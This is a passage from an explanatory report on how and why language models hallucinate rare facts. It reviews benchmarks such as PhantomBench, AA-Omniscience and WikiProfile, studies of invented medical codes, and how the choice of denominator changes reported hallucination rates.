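| Disasters | Subject's own page | 12% | 15% | 37% |
| Disasters | Own page and search results | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Cars | Subject's own page | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| Cars | Own page and search results | 33% | 36% | 41% |

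The rate of unsupported claims rises from head to tail in every row. Some of that rise may occur because Wikipedia pages about obscure rivers are short, which can leave true claims unsupported. Adding search results cut the gap between head and tail roughly in half, from 24 to 13 percentage points for rivers, for example. The smaller gap may not be more accurate, because the checker saw only the five best-matching paragraphs and the added pages may have displaced useful evidence about famous subjects.

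River lengths give a cleaner test, because Braslavski and colleagues could compare them directly with Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error was 51 km for head rivers, 67 km for torso rivers and 99 km for tail rivers, even though popular rivers tend to be longer. But Wikidata has errors too. It listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles.

Other recent results point the other way. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they could about a subject. They measured precision, the share of listed facts that Wikipedia and other web pages confirmed, and recall, the share of facts from those sources that the model had listed. From the least to the most popular of three groups of subjects, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 24% to 29% to 39%, while its precision hardly changed, at 76%, 75% and 79%. With 1,000 facts checked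 in each group, a difference of three or four points could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2's precision varied more, from 51% in the two less popular groups to 63% in the most popular one.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference between GPT-5's results and GPT-5.4's. Giordano and Razniewski told the models that a less popular subject might have only five or ten facts, and that they should return an empty list for a subject they didn't know. In the RiDiC test, GPT-5 wrote nearly as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones, with about 27 claims per tail river and 30 per head river. A model that can choose what to say can leave out facts it is unsure of, but a model asked for one particular birthday can only answer or abstain.

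*LLMpedia* (2026) reports a measured error rate that changed even less with rarity. GPT-5-mini wrote encyclopedia entries, starting from a set of subjects and moving step by step to more obscure ones. The share of claims that the checkers confirmed fell from 94% at the first step to 56% at the sixth, but the share they found false stayed below 2%. The share they could not verify grew from 4% to 43%. *LLMpedia* concludes that the model was not stating more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the checkers lacked evidence. These figures don't establish that, because an invented birthday for somebody with no web presence would also count as unverifiable. The true hallucination rate at the sixth step could be anywhere from about 1% to 44%.

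*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large database of facts generated by GPT-4.1 and likewise found a "notable decoupling" between a subject's public presence and the model's accuracy about it. These three results give reason to doubt that newer models produce more false statements about obscure subjects regardless of the task, but none of them comes from asking models direct questions about rare facts.

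### Invented medical codes

The strongest-looking evidence against a link between rarity and hallucination comes from medicine. SNOMED CT is a medical terminology that assigns each concept a numeric code, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries with the medical phrases marked, and asked for the code of each phrase. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models returned did not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT.

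Born and colleagues measured how common each concept is by counting its occurrences in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between this frequency and the share of invented codes was −0.0386, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect.

The correlation may be weak partly because of the statistic used. Born and colleagues describe a Pearson correlation, which measures a linear relationship, with raw frequency, whereas Mallen and colleagues used the logarithm of popularity. Frequencies are so uneven that a few very common concepts dominate a correlation with raw frequency. If 4,000 concepts followed Zipf's law exactly and the error rate depended only on the logarithm of frequency, the Pearson correlation with raw frequency would be only about −0.38 instead of −1. By the same arithmetic,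 −0.0386 would correspond to about −0.1 on the logarithmic scale, which is still far weaker than the 0.4 that Mallen and colleagues found for GPT-3.

A bigger problem is that the medical study measured how often doctors mention a concept, which is weak evidence of how often training texts pair it with its code. Doctors write "pneumonia" in discharge summaries, not 233604007. To learn the code, a model needs texts that print it next to the name, such as terminology files, software documentation and research papers. Kandpal and colleagues had found that counting mentions of a question's subject, without checking whether the same documents contain the answer, fails when the pairing is rare. If nearly all SNOMED codes are rare in training text, the model may also have seen the pairings at frequencies too similar for any correlation to appear.

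The phrases with the most invented codes fit this explanation. Many were standard blood-test abbreviations, such as MCV and RDW, which are routine in hospital notes. For these, GPT-5.2 often gave a code from LOINC, another medical coding system widely used for laboratory tests. Some of the LOINC codes were correct for the test but still counted as hallucinations because they were not SNOMED codes. The model may have seen these abbreviations more often with LOINC codes than with SNOMED ones.

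Codes also differ from facts in prose because a single wrong digit makes a code wrong, while someone who remembers only the decade of a politician's birth can still state that correctly. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most of the tests it was incorrect in more than 99% of the codes that broke the formatting rules. The prompt also required a code for every phrase, with no option to abstain.

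The correlation covers only codes that don't exist. GPT-5.2 gave the correct code for 30% of the marked phrases and a nonexistent one for 14%, so it gave a real but wrong code for the other 56%. Those answers are also false, and nobody has reported how they vary with frequency. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing coding system, and that system produced both the frequency counts and most of the reference labels. This is a bigger concern for the accuracy figures than for the finding that GPT-5.2 invented codes, which anyone can check against the official list.

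The study does find slightly more invented codes for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest that general concepts are better represented in training data. The study is weak evidence against a link between training exposure and errors, but it is strong evidence against a hospital trusting a model's codes for common conditions just because the conditions are common.

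### Where the sorting goes wrong

Sorting by page views puts a question about one of Einstein's landlords in the most popular group, where a wrong answer raises the error rate for "common" facts. This makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is. Sorting by the popularity of the relation, such as "landlord of", doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tried this and found no consistent pattern across 16 models. They point out that facts with rare relations are often about famous subjects.

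Some errors are more common for more popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by the subject's page views and separated hallucinations that build on something the model associates with the subject from those that don't. The first kind rose from 1% of answers in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular, while the second fell from 94% to 34%. The total still fell from 95% to 48%, but a tester who flags only obscure subjects would miss most errors of the first kind.

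A fact's own frequency may also matter less than the frequency of a competing fact. In controlled training experiments, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that hallucinations increased with the logarithm of how much more common the competing knowledge was. A model could therefore be less reliable on a fact that appears 100 times in its training data than on one that appears 20 times, if the first has a much more common competitor.

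Shared names create competing answers and distort counts of how often a subject appears in text. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. A phrase search for the title would count texts about both books and make the obscure one look common. Braslavski and colleagues found eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia, and found that less popular subjects share names more often, so these mix-ups mostly affect rare subjects.

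Page views reflect what people read at a particular time and in a particular language. Someone who becomes famous after a model's training ends will have many page views but appear in few training texts. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out recent films, books and papers. Page views also differ between languages. For natural disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16. Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the various measures are not interchangeable.

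Combining several measures of popularity can reduce the effect of each one's flaws, but it can also introduce circularity. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, database entries and article length, then adds a weight for the type of subject based on average question scores. If those scores reflect how well models answered, the popularity measure depends partly on the errors it is supposed to predict.

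Questions about equally rare facts can also differ in difficulty, since one with two plausible answers is easier to guess than one with 365. A test with many guessable questions about obscure subjects will therefore understate the effect of rarity. Comparing questions of one type, such as the directors of famous and obscure films, removes much of this problem. Mallen and colleagues did this and found that popularity made no difference to accuracy on questions about countries.

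Testers often have to leave out the rarest subjects because they can't check the answers. Of the 426,449 rivers listed in Wikidata, 40,914 had an English Wikipedia page, and only 17,783 had one that was more than a stub. The RiDiC test drew its "tail" rivers from those 17,783, about 4% of the total. Giordano and Razniewski likewise required a reasonably long Wikipedia article and at least ten database statements for every subject. If errors keep rising as subjects become more obscure, both tests understate how unreliable the models are on the omitted rivers and people.

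## Testing and scoring a model on rare facts

A test of rare facts needs questions whose answers appear in few texts, and a correct reference answer to each. The reference answers are harder to get. If only one obituary gives a deputy mayor's birthday, the tester has to find that obituary and has nothing to check it against. Some test builders deal with this by writing hard questions from specialist publications. Others take subjects from real chatbot conversations and collect web pages about them. A few ask about things that don't exist, so that any informative answer is false.

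### Hard questions from specialist publications

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a closed-book test called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent wrote the test's 6,000 questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

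The agent also revised or dropped bad questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because that tests knowledge of one web page rather than of Python.

The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and explains that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question about coal coke, an answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

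AA-Omniscience's authoritative sources make its reference answers fairly trustworthy, but they also limit the test to facts that an authority has published. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many leading labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. This filtering favors questions that models get wrong for any reason, not only because the fact is rare, so the benchmark can't show whether errors concentrate on rare facts. It is better suited to testing what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

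A benchmark can also become easier as models improve. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed some of the questions because models answered them so reliably. The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### Subjects from real conversations

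*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tests models on subjects that people discuss with chatbots. The researchers extracted names from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations, searched Google for each name and kept the text of up to ten pages as evidence. The 7,917 subjects include Nigeria, a driving school and a brand of beer. For 52% of them, the evidence contained no Wikipedia page, so the test covers subjects that a test built on Wikipedia would miss.

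The researchers asked 15 models of the time to write a paragraph about each subject. As in the RiDiC test, a program checked each claim in the paragraphs, this time against the saved pages. The researchers compared eight of the models, and all eight wrote fully supported paragraphs less often about subjects without a Wikipedia page. Models without web search also did worse on rarer names. The researchers measured rarity by how poorly a small model, Llama 3 8B, predicted the name. This is a rough guide because an oddly spelled name can be hard to predict even if it is famous.

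Zhao and colleagues still had to drop every name for which they found no usable page, which removed the rarest subjects. They also dropped names with several meanings, which rules out mix-ups between namesakes. Their prompt asked what the model knew about the subject instead of repeating the original user's question.

The checking program made mistakes even with access to the evidence. The researchers manually reviewed the claims it had marked as unsupported in three models' paragraphs on 50 subjects. Between 19% and 27% of those claims were not errors. The program had either failed to find the relevant passage or misjudged the passage it found. The review covered only claims the program rejected, so it gives no estimate of how many false claims the program accepted.

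### Names of things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) needs no reference answers because its questions are about 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are altered technical terms from medicine, science and law. A program replaced half of the words in each real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". The other 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places, such as "Battle for Wagner", each made by joining a common pattern to a less common word.

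To check that a name was new, Jung and Gonen searched for it in four capitalizations in Dolma v1.7, an open corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They rejected the name if they found any match, which eliminated 31,001 of 109,573 candidates (28%). They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern, leaving 62,411.

The researchers tested 23 models. Six open models answered questions about every concept, and the other 17 about smaller samples of concepts. The questions were of four basic types. Another model judged whether each response abstained, and expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else all counted as abstaining. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that did not abstain.

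| Question | Six open models, all concepts | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 1,060 terms | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 1,200 events, works and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| What is it? | 33% | 42% | 31% |
| When did it originate or happen? | 22% | 14% | 14% |
| Where did it originate or happen? | 29% | 27% | 28% |

Models were much better at denying that a thing exists than at refusing to describe it. A tester who only asks "Have you heard of this?" will therefore overestimate how well a model handles real questions, because people rarely begin by asking whether the subject exists.

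Hallucination rates varied widely between models, from 7% of responses for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B, averaged over the four question types. Larger and newer models did not reliably hallucinate less. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of them, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a higher rate than Gemini 3.5 Flash in seven of eight comparisons. Specialist training had mixed results. The medical model MedGemma had a rate of 47% on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model it derives from. The legal model SaulLM had a rate of 90% on invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

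The averages for the six open models weight 17 categories equally, so 340 invented holidays count as much as 28,347 medical terms in the largest category. If every concept counted equally, Llama 3.1 8B's rate on "What is it?" would be 19% instead of 14%.

Unfinished answers can also distort a score. GPT-OSS 20B is an open model that generates thinking before it answers. Its hallucination rate on "Where?" questions about invented terms fell from 73% at low thinking effort to 44% at medium effort. But at medium effort the model ran out of space before answering three-quarters of those questions. Jung and Gonen calculated the rate from finished responses, so the improvement may partly reflect which questions dropped out.

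### Can invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

Jung and Gonen compared the invented concepts with real ones, which they classed as rare if they had at most 15 matches in Dolma and common if they had at least 500. They calculated abstention rates for eight models, four question types and two kinds of concept, which gave 64 pairs of rates. Abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with abstention on rare concepts and 0.306 with abstention on common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two rates have in common, which is 60% for rare concepts and 9% for common ones.

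The models also abstained on invented and rare concepts in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, such as admitting ignorance or suggesting a typo. For the median model, 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change kind to match the mix for rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix for common ones.

This correlation is decent evidence that a model that readily describes invented things will also readily answer questions about rare ones. It is weaker evidence than 64 independent data points would be, because the points come from the same eight models and four question types. A model that seldom abstains on anything raises the correlation by itself.

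More importantly, both correlations involve how often models abstain, not how often they are wrong. A model that describes the invented "entermolecule chemistry" is wrong, but one that describes a real disease appearing ten times in Dolma may well be right. A PhantomBench rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean 30% of the model's answers about rare diseases are false. The test also doesn't measure what a model knows, so a model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score. The models with the lowest rates on invented concepts did tend to abstain more on common ones.

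Invented names also test only whether a model recognizes an unfamiliar subject. A model could do well on PhantomBench and still make up an obscure fact about a familiar subject, such as the name of Einstein's landlord.

There are smaller problems with the names and the scoring:

- Some of the names may be real. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 as existing, and 6.9% had a variant, such as a different spelling, that appears in Dolma. Removing either group barely changed the results.
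- Human raters found the invented events, works and places less specific than real rare ones, with an average of 2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale. A vague name may tempt a model to guess what the user meant, or may make the name easier to dismiss.
- A model may silently answer about a similar real thing. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", it may describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which exists. The description could be accurate, but the user would probably not notice the switch.
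- Abstentions can contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found false or invented information in 11, or 17%. One model said that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash" and then offered a doubtful story about a Delta plane and a derailed train.

Web search often helps models abstain on questions about invented names, because the search finds nothing. It would help less with rare real names, because a search may find a few pages about them.

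### When the reference answer is wrong or incomplete

A tester who asks about real things needs reference answers, and for rare facts the sources often disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from such disagreements. They searched web documents that standard quality filters would discard, looking for pairs that gave incompatible answers to the same question. They kept a question only if an automated search found independent support for both answers and human reviewers agreed. The resulting test has 1,094 questions about roughly 400 disagreements.

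The prompt instructed the models to give every value they could recall if reputable sources differed. Of 32 models, Kimi-K3 did best. It gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to 45.3%, and it failed on the other 2.4%. Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one.

Ordinary tests accept one answer per question. If a tester had picked one of the two documented answers at random as the reference for each question, she would have marked about half of Kimi-K3's one-answer responses wrong, even though each of them matches a source. This would have added about 23 percentage points to the model's error rate. If she had always picked the better-known answer, the model would have looked nearly perfect, and the test would not have shown that it was leaving out the other answer.

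A documented answer can still be false. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth and requires both 26 and 27 August 1910. Models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th. A model that gave only the 26th was correct, yet its answer counts as incomplete. Another question requires both 78 and 80 as the number of votes for a New Zealand marriage bill at its first reading, a case Pan and colleagues describe as a corrected tally. The 52.4% therefore measures how many versions a model remembers, and it understates how often the model's answers are true.

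Mistakes in reference answers matter most when the measured hallucination rate is low. If 3% of the references are wrong, a flawless model will appear to hallucinate 3% of the time. Filtering for difficulty can make this much worse, because a question with a wrong reference looks hard. Suppose 2% of the candidate questions have wrong references, and models answer 80% of the others correctly. If the tester keeps only the questions on which models are marked wrong, she keeps all of those with wrong references but only a fifth of the rest. Questions with wrong references then make up about 9% of her test.

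Errors in the reference answers are probably more common for obscure subjects, since fewer people read and correct the sources. Some of the rise in a model's measured error rate from common facts to rare ones may therefore come from the references. To find out how much, a tester can have people check random samples of the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong at each level of rarity.

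### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% if the denominator is all the questions. If the denominator is the 90 questions it attempted, the rate is 33%. AA-Omniscience leaves out the correct answers and divides by the rest:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partially correct answers + abstentions)

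By this definition the rate is 30/40, or 75%. It answers the question "When the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one?" Two more imaginary models show how far apart the definitions can be:

| Responses to 100 questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, by AA-Omniscience's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, 30 wrong, 10 abstentions | 30% | 33% | 75% |
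| 90 right, 10 wrong, no abstentions | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 5 right, 5 wrong, 90 abstentions | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The model with 90 right answers has a hallucination rate of 100%, the worst possible by AA-Omniscience's definition, because it never abstains, and the model that knows almost nothing has the best rate. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a model guesses instead of abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, but the first model's chance of giving a wrong answer is 10%, not 100%.

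Multiplying AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate by (1 − accuracy) gives the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, where accuracy is the share it answered correctly. For the first model in the table, the result is 0.4 × 75%, or 30%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

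For long answers, the tester also has to choose whether to score each claim or each whole response. Zhao and colleagues did both. On the 5,891 subjects that five leading models all described, the evidence supported 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims, an error rate of about 5% per claim. But only 39.7% of its paragraphs had support for every claim, an error rate of about 60% per paragraph. The paragraphs averaged about 27 claims. If the errors had been independent, only about 26% of the paragraphs would have had none, so the errors must have clustered in some paragraphs.

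Counting claims also inflates the score of a model that pads its answers. For a paragraph about Cambridge, the program's list of claims included "The University of Cambridge is a university". The evidence supports this claim, but it is uninformative.

Excluding abstentions can change which model looks best. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims of the 15 models, at 93.4%, but it described only 73% of the subjects. On the 5,891 shared subjects, GPT-4o scored 95.1% and Claude 3 Haiku scored 93.7%. A tester who compares rates per attempt should therefore also compare the models on the questions they all attempted.

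### How one model can score 1% and 81%

In 2025 OpenAI published GPT-5's hallucination rates on three tests that ask for long answers. LongFact-Concepts asks about concepts, LongFact-Objects asks about particular things, and FActScore asks for short biographies. Jackson and colleagues tested GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience the same year. The table shows these results alongside September 2026 rates for two later OpenAI models, reported by Artificial Analysis (2026), and scores from the current version of AA-Omniscience.

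| Model and setting | Test | Denominator | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | LongFact-Concepts, LongFact-Objects, FActScore | Claims | 1.1%, 1.4%, 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | The same three | Claims | 0.7%, 0.8%, 1.0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | AA-Omniscience, 2025 | Questions not answered correctly | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | Questions not answered correctly | 92% |
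| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | Questions not answered correctly | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Questions not answered correctly | About 57% (calculated) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Questions not answered correctly | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Questions not answered correctly | 4% |

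Without browsing, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% on LongFact-Concepts and 81% on AA-Omniscience. The difference in denominators explains only a small part of this gap. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not answer correctly, so the model answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. That is still about 45 times its rate on LongFact-Concepts.

Most of the remaining gap must come from the questions and the form of the answers. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that leading models found hard. GPT-5 could also leave doubtful facts out of a long answer, and each easy fact it included lowered its error rate. Even among the long-form tests, the rate without browsing was more than three times as high for biographies as for concepts. With browsing, OpenAI measured nearly the same rate on all three long-form tests.

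Both numbers are valid, but for different uses. The 1.1% is a fair guide for someone who wants an overview of a well-documented concept. The AA-Omniscience result is a much better guide for someone who needs one exact figure from a specialist field and has no search tool, though the selection of hard questions probably makes it too pessimistic.

The scores from late 2026 show that a model can achieve a low hallucination rate largely by abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B came third at 8%. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion parameters, far too few to hold much specialist knowledge, so it must have abstained on most of what it didn't know. No other effort setting of Carbon or Argon in the ranking did better than 8%, so the 4% rates describe those two settings and not either model as a whole.

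Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is about 57% of the 21% it failed to answer correctly (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). The third-highest net score is 64, and neither of the two Gemini settings is in the top three, so each has an accuracy of at most about 66%. Fable's share of correct answers is therefore at least 13 percentage points higher than either Gemini setting's, and its share of wrong answers is at least 7 points higher.

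Which of these models is better for rare facts depends on how harmful a wrong answer is to the user compared with no answer, so a single hallucination rate isn't enough to choose between them. If testers publish the number of correct, partially correct, wrong and abstaining responses in each stratum, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

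## Finding out whether a fact was never learned, not recalled or confused with another

Suppose a model wrongly gives 4 June as the deputy mayor's birthday. The model may never have stored the right date, it may have stored the date but not produced it in reply to this question, or it may have given the mayor's birthday instead. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, and neither does the error rate.

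The remedy depends on the cause. A model that never stored a date needs more training text, more capacity or a document to read. If it stored the date but can't recall it, reasoning before it answers may be enough. If it mixed up two people, it may need to check its answer against what it has stored about the other person. Retrieval can help in all three cases when a document gives the date. But a developer who misjudges the cause could pay for a much larger model to store facts that the current one already holds.

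### Testing storage and recall separately

**Encoding** means that a model has stored a fact, and **recall** means that it can produce the fact when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with a test called WikiProfile. The test uses only the models' answers, so it works on models whose inner workings are secret. The researchers took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, wrote ten questions about each and put them to 13 models from Google and OpenAI.

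One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

| Questions | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One completion (tests encoding) | The start of the Wikipedia page, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| One question in context (tests encoding) | Nearly the same passage, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
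| Two direct questions (test knowledge) | Only a question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions (test knowledge) | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with them, in two wordings | Love and Money |
| Four multiple-choice questions (test recognition) | The direct and reverse questions with four options each | As above |

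The encoding questions recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the model's training data. If the model has stored Paterson's name, these questions should be the most likely to elicit it.

Each model answers every question eight times. It passes a question if more than half of its answers are correct, not counting abstentions and partly correct answers. It has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. The researchers turned thinking off for the encoding questions, because a model that thinks might work out an answer it hasn't stored. They asked the knowledge questions both with and without thinking.

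A hypothetical model completes the passage correctly three times out of eight but answers the question in context correctly seven times, so it has encoded the fact. Without thinking, it names Paterson nearly every time but the band only twice in eight, so it doesn't yet know the fact. With thinking, it passes all four knowledge questions. This puts the fact in the "recall with thinking" profile, one of five in WikiProfile. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile.

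| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
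| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. The newer GPT-5.2 had encoded 92%, so a later model doesn't always store more facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts although it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed on 34%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures by nearly seven to one for Gemini 3 Pro and three to one for GPT-5.

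The small Gemma models more often failed because they had not encoded the fact. The version with 1 billion parameters had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. The larger model was also better at recall, failing to recall 41% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 91% for the smaller one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size increases what these models encode but does not necessarily improve recall, since recall failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts. That share rose because the larger model had encoded more facts that it could then fail to recall.

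### Storage and recall of rarer facts

To see how rarity affects each step, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of the pages with facts from the most-read fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with the last row calculated from the reported gains:

| Measure | Least-read fifth | Most-read fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
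| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

The researchers infer that the main difficulty with rare facts has moved from storing them to recalling them. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the facts they tested do come from failed recall, but rarity still affects storage. The model had not encoded 5.5% of the facts from little-read pages, against 0.5% of those from popular ones, though this difference rests on only a few dozen facts.

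The pass rules also exaggerate the contrast between storage and recall, because a model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all of four. Suppose a model had a 96% chance of passing any question about a popular fact and an 89% chance for a rare one. If the chances were independent, it would appear to encode 99.8% of popular facts and 98.8% of rare ones, a gap of one point. It would appear to know 85% and 63%, a gap of 22 points. Recall would look like the bottleneck even though the questions testing recall were no harder than those testing storage.

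A model that fails one wording will often fail the other, so real results are not independent and the true distortion is smaller. Under a stricter rule that required practically all of the answers to a question to be correct, the leading models still encoded nearly all of the facts. The recall gap is therefore probably real, but its size depends partly on the scoring rules.

A bigger limit is that the "rare" facts in WikiProfile are not very rare. They all come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training. The researchers also dropped a fact if a model with web search found several possible answers, which removed many poorly documented facts. The deputy mayor probably has no Wikipedia page. The 94.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many birthdays from local obituaries a model has stored. A model also has nothing to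 recall for facts that no training text contains, which are the ones the singleton rate helps to estimate.

This also explains how leading models can store nearly everything in WikiProfile, although capacity experiments show that models fail to store rare facts first. Even a little-read page may appear often enough in training for a model to store its facts. Testers could find out where encoding starts to fail by running the same procedure on local newspapers or company filings. The procedure is largely automatic, and Calderon and colleagues put the cost of profiling one leading model on their questions at about $500.

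### Asking the question the other way round

Rare facts may be harder to recall because the model has seen them in fewer contexts. WikiProfile's reverse questions test one version of this idea. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. Rewording the questions without reversing them made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. If a single obituary gives the deputy mayor's name and then the date, a model may be able to recall the date from the name but not the reverse.

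The difficulty disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had stored the link in both directions and failed only to recall it. But recognizing an answer is weaker evidence of storage than producing it, because a model can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating the others. In the example about Love and Money, the reverse question asks which band former members of Friends Again went on to form, so a model can rule out Friends Again, one of the four options, from the question alone.

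### What thinking can recover

In models trained to think before answering, thinking let them recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall by about 20 points on little-read pages and 11 points on popular ones.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question that takes only one step. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

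- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right by luck.
- The model works out the answer from other facts. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and conclude that Oasis played its first show there.
- The text that the model generates about the band brings the stored answer within reach.

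More variety can't be the main reason, because the models trained to think became more consistently correct. The researchers favor the third explanation, since thinking helped mostly with encoded facts and none of the questions needed a chain of reasoning, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the second. The difference matters for rare facts because a model can reason from general knowledge to a plausible club, but not to an arbitrary birthday.

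Thinking also didn't help every model in the same way. The Gemma models weren't specially trained to think, so the researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning. The three larger versions then answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. The gap between popular and little-read pages did not shrink. Some facts that models knew without thinking became unknown with it, so the profile totals slightly overstate what a model knows when thinking is on.

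### How close small models come to the right answer

When a model gets a fact wrong despite having stored it, the right answer might still have ranked close behind the wrong one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for such near misses in two small open models. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The researchers collected 500 confident errors from each model, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, and checked where the first token of the true answer ranked.

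| Model | Questions | Median rank of the true token | In the top 5 | Below the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA (mostly common facts) | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | PopQA (many rare facts) | 42 | 21% | 35% |
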